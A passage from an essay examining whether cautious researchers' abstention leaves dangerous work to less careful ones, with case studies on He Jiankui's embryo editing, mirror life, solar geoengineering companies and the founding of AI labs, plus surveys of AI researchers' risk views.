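He Jiankui was less careful than the scientists who had held back. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a reliable way to keep a father's infection from reaching his children. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and at least one embryo appeared to be a mixture of edited and unedited cells, yet he went ahead with the pregnancy. The consent form described the project as work on an AIDS vaccine. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him heavily, and found that he and his collaborators had forged ethical approval documents.

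Cautious researchers abstained and an incautious one went ahead, but it is harder to show that he did so because they abstained. He did not take a job that someone else had refused, and no careful team was about to do the work. The court said that he had sought fame and profit. In his ethics application, his team hoped to stand out in a competitive field and predicted an achievement surpassing in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. With those motives, he might have tried regardless of who else was in the field, and sooner if he had thought a famous laboratory was about to beat him.

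The researchers who abstained may still have affected He Jiankui, because they left the distinction of being first unclaimed. He would have had less to gain if a respected group had already produced an edited child. In George's case, abstaining leaves a single job for an employer to fill, but anybody in the world with a clinic and some skill could claim this distinction.

But that group would have had to edit children early, when the method was still unreliable. He Jiankui's project produced three children. A careful team that exposed each child to a tenth of the risk would have matched his expected harm after producing 30. A trial large enough to be informative, together with the clinics that would have copied it, could easily have produced more than 30. On these assumptions, abstaining was safer even if it gave him the opportunity to go ahead.

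Several of the cautious American researchers learned of He Jiankui's plans beforehand. Some advised him not to go ahead, but none made the plans public in time to stop him. It is easier to blame the outcome on their not speaking out publicly than on their refusal to edit embryos themselves.

#### After 2018

The response to He Jiankui was severe enough to discourage imitators. The organisers of the second international summit, where he presented his work, called it irresponsible. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, called for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable gene editing. That year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he intended to produce edited babies, but Russian health officials objected and he announced no pregnancy.

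Companies including Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive entered the field of embryo editing in 2025, the year three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Preventive had raised about $30 million, with backing from the technology executives Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington had trained in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The company said it would first study whether embryo editing could be safe, and would not start a pregnancy unless the evidence supported it.

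This is closer to the replacement the adverse-selection argument predicts. American law bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. Because academic leaders are reluctant and there is no public money, investors have more influence over how the work proceeds. They may want results sooner than a public funder would, and a company can look for a country with looser laws.

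Yet the entrants are not obviously careless. Preventive's stated plan is similar to what many of the abstainers asked for, and Harrington knows the technique far better than He Jiankui did. The prospect of profit also explains why the companies entered, whether or not academics abstained, since would-be parents already pay for embryo screening and some would pay for editing. Academic restraint has probably left regulators with less evidence for judging these companies. If university laboratories had published more on the safety of editing embryos, companies would find it harder to make optimistic claims that nobody could check. By the end of 2025 no company had announced a pregnancy, so their promises had not yet been tested.

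### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life overwhelmingly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise other organisms largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to attack it, and most antibiotics would probably fail too. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years before anyone could build a mirror bacterium.

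The field began with enthusiasm rather than caution. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science, and chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The foundation then funded a group that hoped to design and build mirror cells. The grant was worth $4 million by Ireland's account and $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese, German and European funders supported related work.

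Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that natural life would have no defence against escaped mirror organisms, but hardly anyone followed this up. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. The participants overlooked the danger because they came from the disciplines least likely to notice it, not because they were reckless. Testing researchers' character or working habits would not detect this kind of selection.

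#### How the builders changed their minds

The alarm came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had begun to fund the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks, including mirror cells. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity.

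That group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. She became convinced of the risk and was embarrassed not to have raised it herself. Glass heard the arguments in early 2024. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he told Ornes, because his own work on synthetic cells could help someone make a mirror cell.

In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Its 38 signatories argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The signatories included Adamala, Glass, George Church of Harvard, and Michael Kay, another holder of the 2019 grant. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Church's book *Regenesis*, written with Ed Regis, had promoted mirror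 life as a safely separate form of biology.

The reversal shows that working in a field doesn't always make people complacent. These researchers had invested careers and grants in the project, but became more worried as they learned more. It helped that they were years from success, so they had less to give up by changing course than Fouchier would have had in 2011, when he already had a result to publish. It also helped that Esvelt and Relman approached them privately and asked them to find errors, instead of condemning them in public.

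#### What has happened since

Scientific meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and some other American funders said they would not pay for research leading to mirror organisms. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* records that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium and that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the warning. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so this work cannot receive federal money.

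The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that no binding global ban exists and that many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded research. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed even a narrow moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life.

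The signatories do not believe that anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. But Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND, says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Both can be true if those laboratories have only announced the goal or have since dropped it.

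Work on components of mirror life continues. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*. Adamala would draw the line at building one, because she thinks the rest of the path to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward after that. Zhu thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and that a mirror ribosome could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can.

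Zhu's laboratory was already making large mirror molecules when Adamala and Kay gave up their work, and nothing suggests that he took it up because they left. But their abstention has changed the balance of opinion among the researchers who remain. If the most worried researchers stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the people who build one will tend to be those who think a mirror organism is distant or harmless, even though nobody new has joined the field. We can infer little from this about how carefully they work. Zhu has asked for guidelines on the hazards of all unnatural molecules, which is more than the signatories ask for.

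#### Who might still do it

Ambition is a plausible motive for making a mirror organism, as it was for He. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that the practical case has faded because chemists can now make mirror molecules without a mirror cell. The remaining attraction is the challenge. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass also imagines a commercial route, with a drug company promising to keep its mirror organisms contained and asking the public to trust it. RAND's list of possible builders also includes people who reject the warnings and people who want a weapon.

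Some researchers sincerely doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the bacteria would compete and survive poorly. He is not trying to build one, and he wants the discussion to continue. But someone who shared his view of the risk and had more ambition and enough money would have no reason to stop.

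The unilateralist's curse is a greater worry here than adverse selection, because a single escape could be irreversible. A careful researcher who stayed in the field would not stop the one person confident enough to go ahead, and she might help that person by solving problems that less careful researchers could not. The technical report warned that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns.

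The same consideration limits what the abstainers have achieved. Making a mirror cell requires mirror components and a method for assembling a living cell from parts, and researchers are advancing both for other reasons. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, Adamala's institution, reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that is not alive in the usual sense but could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and allow a wider range of people to attempt it. Abstention is most effective now, while the project still needs large sums and rare skills, and most of the people with those skills have refused.

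Scientists may be able to narrow their disagreement before then. They can test whether immune cells respond to mirror molecules, although they cannot observe how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one. Fady's centre has listed experiments of this kind that would not bring anyone closer to making a living mirror cell. Simulations he co-wrote in 2025 already suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. If the tests also find little immune response, fewer people will be left who could go ahead in good faith, but a strong response would mean that some of those who have stopped may have been wrong to do so.

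## Solar geoengineering: cancelled university experiments and private companies

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the Earth much as large volcanic eruptions do, by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Even research on it is controversial, because critics fear that research will weaken the pressure to cut greenhouse gas emissions and make the technique more likely to be used, which could damage the ozone layer and disrupt rainfall.

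In March 2024 Harvard researchers gave up the best-known outdoor experiment in solar geoengineering. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist who had once directed Harvard's research programme in the field, responded with the adverse-selection argument. *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) quotes him as saying that when responsible researchers decide against such work, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors". An American start-up had already begun releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons.

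The university experiments posed almost no physical danger, so careful working habits matter less here than they do with pathogens. The main danger is what the research might lead to.

### The university experiments

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project with a public grant of £1.6 million, according to Cressey's *Canceled*. Its team planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon. The funder postponed the test in autumn 2011. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* describes a petition demanding that Britain allow no other field trials of such equipment without an international consensus.

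The team cancelled the test in May 2012. The lead scientist, Matthew Watson, gave his reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. No international rules existed for such experiments. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, had also applied with an outside adviser to patent similar balloon technology before SPICE began, and most of the team learned of this only a year into the project. Resolving both problems would have taken so long that the test would have lost its value. The modelling and laboratory work that made up most of SPICE went ahead.

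Two months later, the American businessman Russ George oversaw the dumping of about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. This was ocean fertilisation, a different kind of geoengineering, in which iron feeds plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. A Haida village paid for it, hoping to revive its salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. Scientists condemned the project and the Canadian authorities investigated. An earlier company of George's had announced similar plans in 2007, when oceanographers were still running their own iron experiments, so he had not been waiting for academics to leave the field.

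The Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch started the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). According to the Keutsch Group, they planned to send a balloon up to about 20 kilometres, release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate (the mineral in chalk), and measure how the particles behaved. They chose a balloon partly to avoid developing equipment for cooling the planet, since anyone who tried to do that would more likely use aircraft. Keith, Keutsch and other key staff promised not to patent anything from the experiment.

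The team hoped to test the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami objected. That March, the project's independent advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden more thoroughly. The balloon never flew. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* reports that the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and that Keutsch announced the following March that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* dates the project's start to 2015, about nine years before Keutsch's announcement.

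### The companies

Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to pay for balloons that carry sulphur dioxide towards the stratosphere. Biermann (2023) reports that it claimed two flights in 2022 and planned at least three more for January 2023, each carrying between 10 and 500 grams of particles. The launches took place in Mexico, whose government said in Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) that it would prohibit such experiments and that the company had not asked the government or local communities for consent. The company had also admitted that it did not know the results, because it had not monitored or recovered the balloons.

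Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know where the company was launching and where it got its sulphur dioxide. The EPA (2025) said the company had claimed more than 124 deployments and was banned in Mexico. The agency later withdrew the claim about Mexico, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. Mexico had announced a ban but may not have put it into force.

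The company told the agency that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, Poulin reports. That is roughly 50 times the most SCoPEx planned to release on a flight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree, released more than a hundred million times as much as the company. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told reporters that larger releases would more clearly break the Clean Air Act, but that the one group doing this was "doing almost none of it", according to The Lion's *'Terrible idea'*. Florida and Tennessee have banned solar geoengineering. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left.

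Stardust Solutions is a far larger venture. Three Israeli physicists founded it in March 2023, and it has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round announced in October 2025, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It is developing its own reflective particles and systems for spreading and monitoring them, and hopes to sell the technology to governments. *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* (Meyer, 2025) reports that its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, expects the technology to be ready by the end of the decade and says the company will not use it until governments authorise it to.

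Yedvab also described tests that would begin as soon as April 2026. According to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, a modified plane would draw in air at about 18 kilometres and mix it with the particles on board, so that hardly any particles would escape. It is unclear whether these tests have taken place. SRM360's *Stardust* says the company appears to have run some kind of outdoor experiment, but gives few details. The campaign site Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* dates the company's outdoor hardware tests to 2024.

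Stardust kept its material secret until May 2026, when it released six studies describing particles of silica, the main ingredient of sand. It planned to submit them for peer review, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026).

Meanwhile, public money had returned to the field. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £57 million (about $78 million) to 26 projects on cooling the climate, by Poulin's count. These include modelling, ethics and studies of volcanoes. ARIA says five are outdoor experiments, one of which will try to thicken Arctic sea ice with seawater. Another is led by Hunt, a member of the team whose SPICE balloon test was cancelled in 2012. It will expose milligrams of mineral dust to stratospheric conditions inside a balloon's payload and bring them back.

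### Did the companies fill a gap?

The end of SCoPEx cannot explain why either company started. Make Sunsets launched its balloons in 2022, and Stardust's founders set up their company in March 2023, five months before the Harvard team suspended its work. If the universities left a gap, they did so earlier, either when the Swedish flight was called off in 2021 or when SPICE cancelled its test in 2012.

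The founders' motives do not suggest that they were waiting for a university experiment. Luke Iseman, who started Make Sunsets, drew some inspiration from a science-fiction novel about a billionaire who cools the planet alone. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that Stardust's founders were alarmed that warming was passing the limits in the Paris climate agreement. Yedvab said it would be irresponsible not to have the technology ready when governments wanted it. A successful Harvard flight would not have satisfied either company, since SCoPEx aimed to measure particles, not to cool anything or design a system for doing so.

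The companies also did not take over the work that Harvard gave up. Make Sunsets did not monitor its first balloons, so it produced none of the measurements that SCoPEx was designed to make. Stardust does study how its particles behave, but to develop a product. In the break-even calculation, the chance that somebody else would do what Keutsch had planned was low, at least in the years just after he stopped.

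The case for a gap in money and attention is stronger. Mihara notes that non-profits and public institutions did most of the research until the two start-ups entered the field recently. If a large public programme had already designed and tested particles by 2023, Stardust might have had little to sell. Yet investors gave Stardust $60 million five months after ARIA announced its programme in May 2025. ARIA's budget is about as large as everything Stardust has raised, though it is spread over many projects that have little to do with particles. Public research on that scale evidently did not deter investors, and may have reassured them that governments were becoming interested.

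The companies would probably have entered the field even if SCoPEx had flown. Their timing, motives and choice of work fit this view better than Wagner's, though nobody can know for certain.

The companies differ in how careful they are compared with the academics. Make Sunsets was plainly less careful, since it launched without consent and without a way to learn anything. Stardust has promised contained tests and says it will wait for governments, but it worked in secret for three years and expects to profit if governments decide to cool the planet. Poulin reports that Stardust's investors praise its experienced scientists, while critics object to its lack of transparency. So far the damage has been small because Make Sunsets, the more careless company, has also been the less capable.

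Wagner's worry about irresponsible actors also depends on their being able to act on a large scale. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so anyone who wanted lasting cooling would need to keep aircraft flying for decades. A state could shoot down the aircraft or impose sanctions long before then, so it would have more time to respond than it would if a pathogen escaped.

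### Why the academics stopped

Very few of these academics stopped because they feared the danger, and neither Keutsch nor Keith had decided that the subject was too dangerous to study. Keutsch said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, and he described the field as growing and creating new opportunities. Keith had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023 to lead a new group on climate engineering.

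Watson comes closest, because he thought the SPICE test somewhat premature without international rules. He also found it hard to imagine "a more environmentally benign experiment", and said that many colleagues disagreed with him about the timing. But his doubts may not have been decisive. Peter Cox, who had directed the workshop behind SPICE, pointed out to the Science Media Centre that the project had never met the funder's requirement to consult the public before the test. Hunt said that the funder had taken a very long time to give permission and that the team was tired of waiting.

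It is also uncertain how much the protests achieved. Campaigners credited years of international pressure for the end of SCoPEx (Geoengineering Monitor, *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment*, 2024). That is plausible for Sweden, but Watson (2011) denied that green groups' outcry had directly caused SPICE's first postponement. Opposition had a clearer effect in Alameda, California, in 2024. University of Washington researchers had begun spraying salt water from a retired aircraft carrier there to study how to brighten clouds, and the city council, which had learned of the project from a newspaper, voted unanimously to stop it.

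Somebody could refuse permission for each of the cancelled experiments. SPICE had a public funder, SCoPEx had an advisory committee, and the Alameda project had a host city. Make Sunsets, a company selling to customers and launching its own balloons, had no equivalent. Opposition therefore fell hardest on researchers who had agreed to consult other people, and hardly affected a company that had not. This can make a field less careful even if nobody stays out of it from fear, because projects that ask permission are more likely to be stopped. Persuading worried scientists to stay would not have saved SCoPEx, but rules that applied equally to universities and companies would have removed the advantage of not asking.

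In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, published in *Science*, SCoPEx committee members Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) argued that setting standardised or centralised rules in advance could lessen the tensions around such research. The Harvard team had to help build its own oversight system while seeking approval. Even existing international rules can be read in opposite ways. Mexico's government cited a 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention as a moratorium on geoengineering, while the Keutsch Group cited the same decision's exception for small scientific studies.

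The philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Geoengineering tensions* (2018), examined how such pressures affect scientific careers. Science is productive partly because researchers compete for credit, and they choose topics likely to earn it. Public worry makes geoengineering a risky choice. A researcher may spend years on consultation and oversight that bring little professional reward, may need to master politics and ethics well outside her training, and may still lose the experiment. Much the same happened with SCoPEx. The field's reputation also fits Currie's account. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says that geoengineering was "pretty taboo for a long time".

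By Currie's argument, an ambitious young scientist who thinks the technology perfectly safe has as much reason to choose another subject as one who fears it. The people left are those least deterred by controversy, such as professors with secure posts, entrepreneurs with no academic reputation to protect, and people who care enough about the subject to accept the controversy. This last group could include both enthusiasts and the unusually worried. Public concern may therefore make a field smaller and its researchers less typical without making them more reckless on average.

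### Does careful research make the technology acceptable?

Keith and other supporters of open public research think the greatest danger is an uninformed decision. A government facing deadly heat may turn to aerosols in a hurry, because they are cheap and act fast. Hunt made a similar argument in 2012, predicting that somebody would eventually use geoengineering with or without international agreement, and saying it was better to do sensible research well beforehand. If that is right, refusing to study the technique does not prevent its use, and the people who decide will have to rely only on computer models and a seller's assurances.

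The strongest part of this case is that an experiment could show that a promising material is harmful before anybody has spent billions on it. The Keutsch Group warned that gaps in current simulations "may make the simulations look too good". Calcium carbonate, for example, might damage the ozone layer less than sulphates do, but it does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knows exactly how it would react there. Governments will also need somebody independent to check Stardust's claims about silica, and scientists who hold no patents and publish everything are the obvious people to do it.

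Supporters of a non-use agreement think careful research brings deployment closer. Since January 2022 they have campaigned for governments to refuse public money for developing solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents, and neither deploy the technology nor support it in international bodies. They argue that no system could fairly govern the world's temperature, which would mean deciding how cool the planet should be and compensating countries whose rains failed. Once cooling had begun, it would also have to continue, perhaps for generations, because stopping suddenly would release the warming it had held back.

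On this view, an eminent scientist does more harm than a crank, because a small experiment at Harvard shows other universities that the subject is respectable, attracts donors, and creates a group of experts whose careers depend on further study. Politicians may then cite the research as a reason to postpone emission cuts. The results are also available to anyone. Silvia Ribeiro of ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, wrote in *Usan a México para experimentos de geoingeniería* (2023) that Make Sunsets showed how any entrepreneur could use existing research to start open-air experiments. When Stardust announced its $60 million, Bruggink, Low and colleagues asked in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why advocates of geoengineering were surprised.

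If they are right, the adverse-selection argument fails in this field even when a less cautious group is certain to replace a cautious one. Suppose that a respected team's experiment would raise the chance of harmful deployment by two percentage points, and a disreputable company's by half a point. The team's withdrawal would then reduce the danger even if the company was sure to take its place. These numbers are invented, but it is credible that the team's experiment would raise the chance more. Make Sunsets has helped campaigners against the technology by provoking Mexico to announce a ban and the United States to investigate, and Poulin reports that many researchers think the company discredits their own work.

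A respected institution's legitimacy can also strengthen the case against geoengineering. A warning from Harvard that aerosols destroy ozone would carry more weight than one from a campaign group, and respectable research can end in a warning, as it did with mirror life. How much harm a careful team does by lending its name therefore depends on what it is likely to find and whether politicians would listen to evidence against the technology.

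The two sides also disagree about what creates demand for cooling. Keith's case is strong if climate disasters will push governments towards aerosols whatever scientists do, while the non-use case is strong if governments would never seriously consider them without a body of respectable research. Stardust is betting that governments will want to buy, which supports Keith's view, but it needs published papers and a claim to scientific rigour before they will, which supports his opponents' view. Yedvab's reason for starting the company is nearly the same as Hunt's reason for studying the subject, so the argument for being prepared favours universities over companies only if preparation should also be public and unpatented.

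A non-use agreement that bound companies as well as universities would, like the verified bans Bill Joy wanted, prevent anyone from taking over the work that others gave up. Campaigners have so far stopped university projects without getting such an agreement, so they are open to Wagner's objection even if their larger aim is sound.

### What surveys of climate experts show

If people who underrate the danger of geoengineering are more likely to work on it, researchers in the field should rate its risks lower than similar experts outside it. The available surveys test this only indirectly.

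Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger analysed the views of 723 climate negotiators and scientists in *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (2019). Respondents who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to solar geoengineering than more optimistic respondents. But those who expected severe damage in their own country were more supportive.

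The first result is compatible with adverse selection. If people who are pessimistic about the world tend to oppose geoengineering, and opponents stay out of the field, its researchers will be less pessimistic than climate experts in general. But the survey measured support for the technology, not willingness to study it, and someone who is less pessimistic about climate damage may still expect aerosols to do serious harm. The survey also covered people involved in climate policy generally, and did not compare geoengineering researchers with similar colleagues who had refused the work.

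In late 2025, *New Scientist* polled climate scientists who had worked on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Roughly two-thirds of the 120 or so who replied expected large-scale solar geoengineering this century, and about half thought a rogue actor was likely to carry it out. Many more scientists ignored the poll than answered it, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. The respondents' expectation conflicts with the finding the Salata Institute reported, and it could encourage the replacement excuse.

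The researchers' statements suggest that they were wary of geoengineering. Watson kept a blog called "The Reluctant Geoengineer". Hunt said in 2012 that he was not at all keen on geoengineering and hoped nobody would ever have to use it, and he compared it to chemotherapy, which is unpleasant but better than dying of cancer. Scientists defending a controversial project have a reason to sound reluctant. But Hunt also said he was doing the research because he feared the world would fail to cut its emissions, as one would expect if alarm draws some careful people into the field.

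## AI: who joins, who refuses and who leaves

If the adverse-selection argument applies to AI, people who build frontier AI, the most capable systems, should be less worried about the danger than equally able people who chose not to build it. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups directly. The evidence consists of AI companies' accounts of why they started, surveys that mostly sampled other researchers, and public statements by people who joined or quit.

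The prediction runs into trouble at once, because people who were worried about AI founded two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Companies founded out of caution

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" owned by a non-profit, and thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best people. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the records of a later lawsuit between the two men.

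The project became OpenAI. In its launch announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In a November email to Musk that OpenAI later published, Altman had said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

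Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need access to the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and if future models are very dangerous, researchers will need those models to prove it. The company admitted research done for safety reasons might speed up the release of dangerous technology. But it thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

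Founding a careful company is the opposite of abstaining, and the reason for doing it is much the same as the one the older chemist gave George. But George would have filled an existing post, whereas a founder creates new ones. A careful new company therefore makes people safer only if it improves what its rivals do or takes work away from them.

Suppose two companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the combined risk is 19%. A careful third company with a 4% chance raises the total to about 22%. To bring it back to 19%, the newcomer would have to cut each rival's risk from 10% to about 8%. It might do so by hiring away their best people, as Altman hoped, or by developing safety methods that the rivals copy.

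Critics say that the new companies mainly added competition. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a forum post from September 2025, claims that founding a "safety-first" company that then competed on capabilities brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing else the company did could make up for it. The post's author calls it a countercase, not a balanced analysis. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's core views, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed the strong incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to speed up, or explained why other companies would take notice of its safety research.

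The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without these companies. But Anthropic's founders were unusually productive. Anthropic says that members of its founding team had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. Very able people can advance a dangerous technology a long way while worrying about it, as Hans Bethe did with the hydrogen bomb.

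The same reasoning can justify one new company after another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator too. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, and Sutskever left in 2024 to start another company, Safe Superintelligence. Each group could sincerely believe that it would be more careful than the existing companies, but they cannot all be the most careful. Anyone who can raise the money can act on this belief without the others' agreement, so, as in the unilateralist's curse, the number of companies depends on the people most confident in themselves.

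A careful company also can't tell from this reasoning when to stop. According to Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, as quoted by Futurism, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Gan's model only partly supports this, because in it a company that slowed down alone still reduced the total risk.

### What researchers say in surveys

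Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, most of them authors of papers at a leading conference, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied were academics, 18 worked in industry and ten were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of the statements:

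| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

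In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the abstract). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both. Evidently, people can think researchers should be concerned without thinking the danger is high.

Industry staff were slightly less worried about catastrophe than academics were, as adverse selection would predict. But the gap is only 0.3 points on the first statement, and the published percentages suggest that only about 14 people in industry answered these questions, so it could easily be due to chance. Industry staff also had slightly less faith in the off switch than academics did. They were the least likely of the three groups to think safety work wastes time, so people can evidently think a danger is exaggerated and still want precautions.

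These are not quite the right groups to compare, because Field did not separate the staff of frontier companies from other engineers in industry, and most academics have not refused a job at OpenAI.

Field was more interested in what researchers knew. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Field suggests that scepticism about the danger may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

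If so, AI companies could be short of worried people simply because they recruit from a profession that has seldom met the arguments, much as nobody at the 2019 mirror-life meeting had the training to notice the danger. But familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field asked participants to read a short passage, which for some was a warning about AI or an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay, and found no clear effect on their views. This is a weak test, but it provides no evidence that people quickly become worried after reading about the risks.

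In early 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed researchers working on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, what would become Anthropic, and several non-profit and university groups. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Of the 44 who replied, 91% put the chance at 10% or more. The survey is now mainly of historical interest.

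Estimates in the wider profession were lower. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at major machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Field gives a figure of roughly 40% for the group's 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

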